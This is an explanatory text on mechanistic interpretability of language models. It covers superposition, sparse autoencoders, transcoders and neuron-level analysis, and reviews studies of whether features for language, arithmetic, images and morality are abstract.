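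The idea that features are directions comes partly from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests that one direction corresponds to gender and another to royalty. Directions also suit a network's arithmetic, because a neuron takes the dot product of its key and its input, and so can detect any property that lies along a direction in a single step. But most of the infinitely many directions in a vector space don't correspond to any particular property.

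Beckmann and Queloz put more weight on how the model uses a feature. They describe a feature as a distinction that the model learns to draw because it helps predict the next token. A direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might track bridges or famous landmarks in general, so they also ask whether it reaches its highest activations only when the bridge is present. Even then, the direction could be a by-product of something else, so to count as representing the bridge, it must also play a causal role that helps explain why the model handles the subject well.

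Something can be a feature under one definition but not under another. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its feed-forward block. One neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Its value is a direction, and the block adds this value to the stream whenever the neuron fires, so the neuron affects the model's predictions. It is a feature if features are directions or whatever the computation uses, but not if they have to be properties that people can name. In the earlier toy example with an extra number for capital letters, the property was easy to name and had its own direction, but nothing in the model used it, so it is not a feature if features are whatever the computation uses.

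### Why one neuron responds to several things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A text can have far more than 512 properties that help predict the next word, so if a block with 512 neurons represents most of them, many will have to share neurons.

Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can have several meanings even without superposition. Suppose four kinds of text are equally common, each has its own next word, and the model has a single neuron that either fires or does not. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model predicts the next word perfectly for that kind and splits its probability evenly among three words for the rest. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two kinds, the model always splits its probability evenly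 between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

They also trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time. This rules out superposition, yet the neurons still responded to several things. Finding a polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show that a block uses superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

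*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with colours. Suppose a model has only two numbers to represent red, green and blue. It can give each colour a direction, spacing the three evenly around a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at about (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at about (−0.5, −0.87). The model represents several colours at once by adding their vectors. It reads a colour back by taking the dot product of the sum and that colour's direction, then applying ReLU.

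| Colours present | Vector | Red, green and blue before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 readings for green and blue in the first row are interference from red, the only colour present. ReLU removes them. With two colours present, the model gets the right colours but at half their strength. With all three at full strength, the vectors cancel out, so the model can't distinguish white from black. Similarly, a dark red with one third red and no green or blue has the same vector, (0.33, 0), as a salmon pink with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue.

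The scheme works as long as no more than two colours are present at once, because every vector then corresponds to exactly one combination. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning each feature is absent most of the time. If each colour appeared independently in one text out of 100, all three would appear together in one text out of a million.

Interference can also be positive. With five features spread evenly around the circle, each overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31, so an active feature makes both neighbours look slightly active. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings but also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

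The number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, when the directions are spread as evenly as possible, a readout of this kind can identify any set of active features up to a size proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. If the active features are chosen at random, it can almost always identify considerably larger sets.

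Training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, and at 90% it represented all five in a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how far this applies to real networks. There is some evidence from word vectors, where the vector for "tie" mixes directions, including one close to words for clothing and another close to words for competition records.

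If a feed-forward block uses superposition, each feature is a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. Looking at neurons one at a time would then be a poor way to find features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to unmix superposed features. It takes a vector from the model, such as a block's neuron activations at one position, and rewrites it as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Each direction belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent.

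The first half, the encoder, works out how active each latent is. It subtracts a constant vector from the input x and compares the result with the latent's own reading vector:

latent activation = ReLU(reading vector · (x − constant) + bias)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from these activations:

reconstruction = constant + sum over latents of activation × direction

Training then adjusts the reading vectors, directions, constant and biases to reduce a loss with two parts:

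loss = squared difference between x and reconstruction + λ × sum of activations

The number λ sets how strongly the loss penalises activity. In the colour example, an autoencoder with the right three directions could rebuild the vector (0.33, 0) perfectly as either dark red or salmon pink. The activations add up to 0.33 for dark red and 2.33 for salmon, so the penalty favours dark red, which is wrong if the true colour was salmon. The method is based on the assumption that features are sparse, and it finds a sparse description whether or not that description is right.

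Some newer versions replace the penalty with a fixed rule, such as keeping only the 32 most active latents. After training, researchers look at the texts that activate each latent and try to name what those texts have in common. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron block, with between 512 and 131,072 latents. The numbers grow quickly for larger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the 239,616 feed-forward neurons of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with the 425,984 latents in a standard set of autoencoders for that model.

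### Transcoders and the problem with proxies

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector it receives, so it describes a state of the model but not how the model computed it. A transcoder receives the same input as a feed-forward block and is trained to approximate the block's output while keeping few of its own units active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders. Researchers can replace the blocks with transcoders and study the resulting model, which *Circuit Tracing* calls a replacement model.

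The latents belong to these separate networks. The original model doesn't compute the latents' activations when it runs, and its weights don't contain the latents. The separate networks also reproduce the block's output only partially. For the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a standard sparse autoencoder captures about 70% of the variance in that output, and a standard transcoder captures about 64%.

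Even a perfect imitation could work differently from the original, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list (Olah, 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*). The abstract *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an example from a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew. Transcoders that spanned several layers matched the model's outputs but explained them wrongly, replacing a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations.

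A proxy such as an autoencoder latent can still lead researchers to a real feature. When an autoencoder reconstructs a vector in the residual stream, each latent's direction is also a direction in the stream, so researchers can change the model's vector along it and observe the effect. The Golden Gate Bridge direction passed a test of this kind. Such tests provide evidence about the model itself, whereas a convincing list of texts for a latent may reflect only the autoencoder.

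### Comparing neurons with their proxies

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye and colleagues tested how much better proxies are than the neurons they replace. A feed-forward block has the same form as an autoencoder's decoder, since both add up directions weighted by activations. The researchers therefore treated each neuron as a latent, with its value vector as the direction, and ran tests designed for sparse autoencoders on the block itself.

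The comparison used GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Other groups had already trained the autoencoders on the outputs of feed-forward blocks. Transcoders were available only for Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. The tests came from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. The comparison also included models with random weights and a version of the feed-forward block that kept only the ten strongest neurons at each position.

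Two of the tests are especially relevant. Sparse probing selects the few neurons or latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment. It then trains a probe on them to detect that property, and the score is the probe's accuracy on new texts. In the description test, the language model GPT-4o writes a short description of what activates a neuron or latent, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate that neuron or latent. The table gives results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

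| Source of features | Sparse probing | Description test | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The block's neurons | 0.827 | 0.710 | 100% |
| Ten strongest neurons only | 0.768 | 0.772 | 16% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.782 | 70% |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.790 | 64% |
| Model with random weights | 0.798 | 0.679 | 100% |

The neurons explain 100% of the variance because they are the block, and this is also true in the random model. On probing, the neurons come within 0.02 of the sparse autoencoder and within 0.03 of the transcoder. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons and the autoencoder are nearly equal, at 0.876 and 0.879. These differences are far smaller than the margins of error, which are about ±0.16 for the Gemma probing scores. Neurons and proxies therefore can't be distinguished on this benchmark, but that doesn't establish that they are equally good.

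Other tests gave mixed results. The neurons were better at keeping a simple concept, such as a word's first letter, in one place, while the autoencoder tended to split it among several latents. But the random model did almost as well as the neurons on this test, so training can't explain much of their success. The autoencoder was better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, but Ye and colleagues found that test highly unstable. In a test of changing one fact about a subject without changing others, edits to either neurons or latents changed the intended fact in about 1% of cases or fewer.

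Reading a block's most active neurons reveals only a small part of what it writes. The descriptions of the ten strongest neurons score well, but these neurons explain only 16% of the block's output, and most of the rest comes from the other 9,206. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest explain 24%. The comparison with the autoencoder's 70% is somewhat unfair, since the autoencoder has about 100 latents active at a time. Still, the block's output is spread over many neurons, as we would expect if it uses superposition.

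### Whether proxies find the same features

The methods score similarly but often find different things. Ye and colleagues compared the output directions of the transcoder's 16,384 latents with the value vectors of the block's 9,216 neurons, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For 66% of latents, even the closest neuron had a cosine below 0.3, and only 3.2% had a match above 0.9. Conversely, 41% of neurons had no close counterpart in the transcoder.

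The hopeful explanation is that the transcoder has separated features that the block's neurons mix together. If a feature is spread over twenty neurons, its direction needn't resemble the value of any one of them. The transcoder may instead have introduced features that aren't in the block. Ye and colleagues say that their analysis can't settle which explanation is right. It would help to know how many of the unmatched directions change the model's behaviour in the expected way when researchers intervene on them.

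One author also judged 50 features from each method, 200 in total, without knowing which method each came from. For each feature, the author saw the ten texts that activated it most and decided whether it followed a surface pattern such as a particular word, a broader concept such as a topic or sentiment, or no clear pattern.

| Source of features | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
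| The block's neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten strongest neurons only | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The methods found similar numbers of concepts, but none found many. The transcoder's main advantage was in surface patterns. Only 8 of the 50 neurons followed a concept, and 36 followed no pattern that the annotator could see. The 2020 annotation study described earlier was much more encouraging, with at least one pattern found for every neuron, but it used an easier standard.

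These numbers are rough because they come from one annotator and 50 features per method. Eight out of 50 is compatible with a true share of about 8% to 29%. The evaluation also didn't include features from a random model, so we don't know how many concepts the annotator would have seen in those.

In a further sample, a different author found concepts in 32% of the features on which the block and the transcoder closely agreed, 28% of those found only by the transcoder and 16% of those found only among the neurons. So the transcoder's unmatched latents are not obviously meaningless. But a clear theme in ten texts shows that a person can interpret a latent, not that the model uses it.

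### What random networks score

Probing a trained model's neurons gives a score of 0.83, while probing those of a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, gives 0.80. Guessing would give 0.50, so the random model achieves about nine tenths of the trained neurons' improvement over guessing. Any claim to have found features based on the trained score has to rest on the 0.03 difference between the two models.

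Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) help explain this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. In many settings, the latents from the random models were about as easy to describe as those from the trained ones. When they replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, the scores for these descriptions fell almost to chance. A random network processes the same token consistently, so it preserves information about which words are in the text, and an autoencoder can pick up that information.

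Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the latents, in whether each responded to one token or to many. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. Training therefore changes what the autoencoder finds, but the usual scores don't detect this change.

A high score can also come from the autoencoder itself. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each vector. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders captured 71% of the variance. But three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

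They then trained autoencoders on real vectors from Gemma-2-2B while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts near random values. When each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, the autoencoders scored nearly as well as normal ones on description (0.88 against 0.90) and as well or better on editing facts.

This baseline is less random than it sounds, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in an entirely new direction. Autoencoders with completely frozen directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal ones, but probing accuracy was 0.70 for both. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with sentiment or topic by chance.

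Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method. That seems right, because a random baseline can't show that trained models lack features. But a score is evidence of features only to the extent that it exceeds what a random model achieves.

Measured this way, the comparison by Ye and colleagues looks less even. In the description test on Gemma-2-2B, the neurons scored 0.03 above the random model and the autoencoder scored 0.10 above it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the margins were about 0.10 for the neurons and 0.16 for the autoencoder. But keeping only the ten strongest neurons closes most of the gap between neurons and autoencoder in both models, so the autoencoder's advantage may come largely from having fewer units active at a time.

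### Splitting a neuron's weights

Another approach keeps the neuron but divides it into parts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method that needs only the neuron's weights, not text. It starts from vocabulary projection, which shows the words that a vector promotes. A vector with one clear meaning should give very high or very low scores to a few related words and unremarkable scores to the rest. Such scores have high kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values lie far from the average. Avrahamy and colleagues found that kurtosis rises sharply early in training, so high kurtosis is unlikely to be an accident of the architecture.

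ROTATE takes one of a neuron's weight vectors and searches for a vector with higher kurtosis, using a penalty to keep the new vector close to the original. It then hides the words that stand out most and searches again, for a total of 50 searches. The resulting vectors, called vocabulary channels, should each capture one of the neuron's meanings.

The researchers tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each channel of these neurons, then wrote some texts that fit the description and some that did not. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron more strongly than the others. Between 46 and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33 to 49% for descriptions based on sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25% for a random baseline. The channels therefore capture something real about the neurons,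 but in three of the four layers about 40% or more of them failed.

They also removed channels from the weights. For a neuron's reading vector, they assigned each text to the channel it matched best. Removing that channel pushed the neuron's activation towards zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. The drop is partly built into the design, since the assigned channel is the one with the largest dot product. The small effect of removing other channels is more informative, because it suggests that a neuron's meanings are fairly separate. They tested the writing side by having the model spell out the contents of the neuron's value vector. Removing a channel cut the appearance of its words by 87 to 90%, but this doesn't show how ordinary text would change.

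The result complicates the idea that a neuron is an entry. A neuron may read several separable things, but it has only one activation and one value, so it writes all of its output channels together whichever meaning makes it fire. A neuron like the one described earlier, which responds to two senses of "press", adds the same vector for both, apart from its strength and sign. Other neurons have to reinforce the appropriate part and cancel the rest, so the meaning of the block's output depends on the combination of neurons.

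### The case for the neuron

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for treating neurons as the basic unit. They looked for the smallest group of units in Llama-3.1-8B that controls whether a verb agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They estimated how much each neuron affected the choice of verb, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text, were enough to preserve the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly. Disabling those neurons removed nearly all of that preference. Sparse autoencoders did not produce smaller groups.

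Earlier studies had found neurons much less efficient, partly because they used the block's output vector instead of its neuron activations. With the same scoring method, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units when they used activations. This is probably because the activation function works on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the scores (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate the scores by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). So we can't swap the neurons for another set of axes without changing the computation, as we could with the numbers in the output vector.

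The researchers also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons for this question. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

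These causal effects were measured on the real model, so it is hard to maintain that single neurons are never meaningful. But a neuron can matter for one task and do something unrelated in another, so a small circuit for verbs doesn't show that its neurons have only one meaning. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand from a much longer list, partly for their descriptions. Those descriptions came from an automated method that Avrahamy and colleagues used as a baseline. On texts that activated a neuron moderately instead of most strongly, a language model judge preferred descriptions built from channels to the baseline's in 63 to 69% of comparisons. A neuron's description may therefore fit its strongest activations but miss much of what else it does.

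The evidence suggests that some neurons approximate features well, but most do not. This fits the human evaluation, where a minority of neurons had a clear pattern. It also fits the 16% figure, since a few strong neurons can determine a particular choice between two words while contributing only a small part of the block's output.

### Features in the block and features in the stream

Much of the disagreement about features comes from looking for them in different parts of the model. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the neuron activations inside a block, while Ye and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the blocks' outputs. Heap and colleagues worked with the residual stream, as did Korznikov and colleagues. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) compared several locations and found that the neurons inside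 the block best matched basic linguistic concepts.

Inside the block, the natural candidates for features are neurons or patterns of neurons, which are active only while the block processes a position. In the stream, the candidates are directions. The individual numbers in the stream's vector have no special meaning, because we could rotate the whole stream, along with every vector that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would produce the same outputs. Later layers also read the stream, so a direction there can affect the computation long after the block has acted.

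A feature in the stream can come from the token's starting vector, from attention, from any earlier block, or from several of these together. An autoencoder trained on the stream receives only their total, so finding a feature there doesn't show that a particular block contributes to it. To show that, researchers have to measure what the block itself adds. In the toy model from the first section, the stream goes from (2, 1) to (1, 2). An autoencoder applied after the block gives an activation of 2 along the direction for "money", but the block added only 1 of that.

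## What makes a feature abstract

A feature is abstract if it responds to a meaning however the text expresses it. An abstract feature for danger would be active for "the ice is thin" and for the same warning in Korean. It would stay inactive for a band called Danger, where the usual word appears without its usual meaning. We therefore need to test both that the feature's activity stays about the same when only the form changes and that it changes when the same form takes on a different meaning.

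A neuron can easily pass just one of these tests. A neuron that fires equally on every text passes the first because translation doesn't change its activation. A neuron that detects the word "danger" will distinguish most texts about danger from most other texts, even though it responds only to the word.

Abstractness comes in degrees. A feature may stay active when the wording of a text changes but not when the language changes, so an experiment can only show that a feature is abstract with respect to the changes tested.

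### Abstract, general and late

A feature can be general, meaning that it applies to many texts, without being abstract. A neuron that fires at every comma is very general but not abstract, because it responds to a mark on the page. The Golden Gate Bridge direction described earlier is narrow, since it concerns a single bridge, but it is fairly abstract because it was active for texts in many languages and for pictures.

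Depth is also a poor guide to how abstract a neuron is. The 2020 annotation study found that the patterns that activate neurons tend to become less superficial in later layers, but the last layers also have to produce a particular word in a particular language. A late neuron might respond to many different questions whose answer is "dog" and then promote the English word "dog". Its key would be somewhat abstract, but its value would be tied to a word. We therefore need to judge how abstract each neuron's input and output are separately.

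### Language

Translation is a good test of abstraction because it changes nearly all the words and keeps most of the meaning. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, gave several language models the same questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean, and compared the vectors at the last token of each question. In Llama-3-8B, the vectors were grouped by language in the first layers, moved together in the middle and separated again in the last layers. The Japanese and Korean vectors never fully joined the others, while the Dutch and Italian ones stayed close to the English ones throughout.

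Translations can lie in the same region without having similar vectors, so the researchers also found each question's five nearest neighbours among the English vectors and, separately, among the vectors of another language. They then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. This overlap was also highest in the middle layers, so the most language-independent part of the model is well before the end.

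Tezuka and Inoue then looked for neurons in the feed-forward blocks that cause these movements, which they call transfer neurons. They calculated a centre for the shared region by averaging the vectors of English questions and their translations. A neuron's score measures how far its contribution moves the stream towards that centre:

score = average over questions of [similarity(stream + activation × value, centre) − similarity(stream, centre)]

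Similarity is measured by cosine. For example, if the stream is (2, 1), the centre is (1, 1) and the neuron adds (0, 1), the cosine rises from 0.95 to 1, so the neuron scores 0.05. The researchers searched layers 1 to 20 for neurons that move text into the shared region, and layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move it back out towards a particular language, using that language's centre.

An English question is normally more similar to its own translation than to an unrelated question in the other language. Switching off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of the first kind, about 0.2% of all neurons in the model, removed most of that difference, although some remained for Dutch and Italian. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers changed almost nothing. This comparison is lenient because the researchers had chosen the transfer neurons for their large effect on the stream, and random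 neurons probably add much less to it.

Different languages use many of the same neurons to enter the shared region. The overlaps that Tezuka and Inoue report imply that Dutch and Italian share about 857 of the 1,000 neurons listed for each language, and that Japanese and Dutch share about 561. Of the neurons that move text back out of the region, Japanese and Dutch share fewer, about 374.

Transfer neurons are not quite abstract features. The centre is an average over all the questions, so moving towards it doesn't represent any particular meaning. But the neurons probably also help to put each question in the right place, because switching them off erases the difference between translations and unrelated questions. That would not obviously happen if they only shifted every Japanese question by the same amount. The evidence suggests that feed-forward blocks help to make the model's vectors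 less dependent on language, but doesn't show which meanings they represent.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced its answers using transcoders, the sparse imitations of feed-forward blocks described earlier. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and other features tracked the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. This is better evidence of abstraction, because the same change had the same effect in three languages. However, the features belong to the transcoders and need not match individual neurons in the model.

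### Arithmetic

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because "12 + 30", a line of Python and a story about apples can all express the same problem. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each detect a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. For 137 + 46, one neuron might promote results between 150 and 200 and another might promote results ending in 3. Together they would favour 153, 163, 173, 183 and 193, and other neurons could narrow these down to 183. The study mostly used problems written in symbols, so the neurons might have depended on the notation.

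Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models use the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by how much the answer changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with one from a different problem. They then kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. The three lists overlapped most at 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less when they were longer, so the formats share a core of important neurons.

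For addition and subtraction, the researchers kept roughly 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer and set the other neurons in the later blocks to their average activations, leaving attention and the earlier blocks unchanged. The model kept nearly all of its performance. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

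Naganna and colleagues also used the shared neurons to repair mistakes. Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of the multiplication problems in code but only 65.3% as word problems, so it could solve many problems in one format but not another. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from a successful run in code or words into a failed run on the same problem in symbols. The table shows how many failures this repaired, using about 50 neurons per layer for addition and subtraction. It also shows how consistently an automatic method labelled the neurons' patterns across formats.

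| Operation | Failures repaired | Neurons with the same labels in all three formats | Average overlap of labels between two formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | over 97% | 53.9% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | over 97% | 23.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| Division | about 90% from words, less consistent from code | 24.8% | 0.67 |

Naganna and colleagues conclude that arithmetic is largely independent of format at the level of neurons. They repaired failed runs by copying in neuron activations from a successful run in another format. These repairs show mainly that the neurons' outputs have the same effect in each format. The researchers copied activations from layer 16 of 32 onwards, and a probe could read the successful run's answer from the residual stream by layer 19. In many cases, they may simply have copied "the answer is 183" from one run to the other.

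The labels support the same conclusion. For addition written in symbols, nearly four fifths of the labels in Llama-3-8B describe the result, such as its range or its digits, and the rest describe the numbers being added. The model also had to write the answer as the same single token in all three formats, so a neuron that promotes the token "183" would look independent of format even if it had no connection with quantity. It would help to repeat the test with some answers written as digits and others as words.

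The average match rate for labels, 30.6% across the four operations, comes from a strict measure. A neuron can have several labels, and it counts as a match only if all of them agree in all three formats. The average overlap between two formats was 0.75, well above chance, so the neurons respond to similar patterns in each format, though often not to identical ones.

The earlier stages seem to depend more on format. Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), cited by Naganna and colleagues, found a small set of attention connections that brings the numbers to the last position in direct arithmetic, but the same set was not enough for word problems or code. Attention may therefore have to collect the numbers in different ways before the same late neurons can produce the answer.

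### Images and text

A picture and a sentence have even less in common on the surface than two languages do. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann and colleagues connected an image encoder to a language model trained only on text. They trained only the linear map between them, using image captioning as the task. The map's output vectors did not correspond to words describing the image. Neurons in the language model's feed-forward blocks converted them into representations of such words, and changing these neurons' activity affected the captions.

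The language model's weights had not changed, so these neurons must have learned from text alone to promote the right words. But the map had learned to produce vectors that led to good captions, so it may have found inputs that happened to trigger the right neurons. The researchers called a neuron multimodal if it turned image input into related words. To count as abstract in the sense used here, it would also have to respond to text about the same thing.

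### Morality and the word "morally"

Morality is the hardest case, and it matters most here because Bombaerts and colleagues' claim is about moral attention. A sentence about stealing medicine for a dying child is about morality, but it also prompts readers to judge someone's conduct and describes something good or bad happening to a person. If it ends in "is morally", the word "morally" is an obvious cue as well. A component that responds to this sentence could be responding to any of these properties.

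*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* uses pairs of short phrases to separate moral judgments from other norms and from descriptions. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In a pair about another norm, someone verifies a surprising statistic before citing it or simply trusts it. Descriptive pairs concern things, such as a good or bad harvest, without judging anyone. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. On a moral rating scale from 0 to 3, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2. Each phrase appeared both with and without the word "morally" after it.

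The word "morally" explained most of the activity of supposedly moral features. The researchers had used sparse autoencoders, nearly all trained on the residual stream, to find latents that distinguished moral from neutral prompts. When they added "is morally" to descriptive phrases like "The harvest after a season of steady rain", these latents were 70 to 99% as active as they were for moral phrases. When they removed the word from the moral phrases, activity fell to 1 to 33% of its previous level. The latents therefore fail both tests of abstractness, since they respond to the word even in phrases with no moral meaning and hardly respond to moral phrases that lack it.

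The study's main result concerns attention heads. For every pair, the researchers patched one head's output from the better phrase into the run on the worse phrase, measured how much the verdict changed, and calculated each head's share of the total effect. In each of the 14 models, they examined ten heads that an earlier search had identified as moral. These heads' share was the same for moral pairs as for other norms when the prompt included "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and slightly smaller for moral pairs when it didn't (0.90).

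Removing the ten heads affected the model's preferences about other norms at least as much as its moral ones. With the word "morally", removing them cut the model's preference for the better phrase by a median of 23% in moral pairs and 28% in pairs about other norms, compared with about 1% for ten random heads. Without the word, the heads accounted for the same share of the preference even for phrases like "Winning the raffle at the village fair", where something good happens to a person but nobody's conduct is judged. The heads seem to help evaluate things as good or bad in general.

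This evaluation is fairly abstract, because it applies to kindness, manners and evidence. But it may depend on how the model has to answer. The researchers usually measured the verdict by the probabilities of words such as "good" and "wrong". When the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", removing the heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and in 7 for other norms.

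### Moral directions in the residual stream

Models can still distinguish morality from other norms. The researchers gave each model five example sentences, then phrases followed by "is a matter of" to complete with one of five standards. The model's preferred standard matched the annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time. The researchers also wrote pairs that differ only in who might suffer, such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt", which is more a matter of morality, or "your own seatbelt", which is more a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the earlier phrases picked out the moral version from the model's vectors in 90% of these pairs.

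This is good evidence of an abstract distinction, because the relevant meaning changes while nearly all the words stay the same. However, the distinction seems to have only a small influence on the verdict. Removing the direction associated with moral words from the residual stream weakened the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. The removal affected other pairs less or not at all.

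Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for separate directions for different kinds of moral concern. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and calculated a direction for each of these five in 14 models. To get each direction, they averaged the residual stream over roughly 200 short scenarios about that concern and subtracted the average for other scenarios, including breaches of social convention.

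They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models without instruction tuning, all five directions separated the relevant posts from the comparison texts. The posts came from a different source and had a different style, so this is a useful test of whether the directions still work when the wording changes. Some of the differences were small, though. Even at the layer where the separation was greatest, the guaranteed minimum was that a relevant post scored higher than a comparison text just over 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

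Adding a direction to the residual stream also changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. The change was roughly proportional to the strength of the intervention in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. So the directions affect behaviour, but Yu and colleagues measured them in the residual stream, not in the feed-forward blocks.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained separate probes for six moral concerns on the vectors after each layer. The six directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Scenarios in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a patient's pain, had directions that partly combined those of the two concerns.

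The directions may have something other than morality in common. Each probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that the directions could share a sensitivity to emotional content. They could also share the general evaluation of good and bad found in the 14-model study, where the directions separating acceptable from unacceptable phrases were very similar for moral pairs and for other norms, with cosines between 0.72 and 0.94. The probes also had little data, with 64 sentences to set 2,049 parameters in the smaller models.

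### Moral units in the feed-forward blocks

Only a few studies measure the blocks themselves. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, the feed-forward blocks together directly contributed about 73% of the final difference between positive and negative answer words, much more than attention. The blocks clearly help produce moral verdicts, but this result doesn't show whether anything in them is specifically moral. The large effect of patching the first block, described earlier, comes from the identity of the changed word, which is nearly the opposite of an abstract feature.

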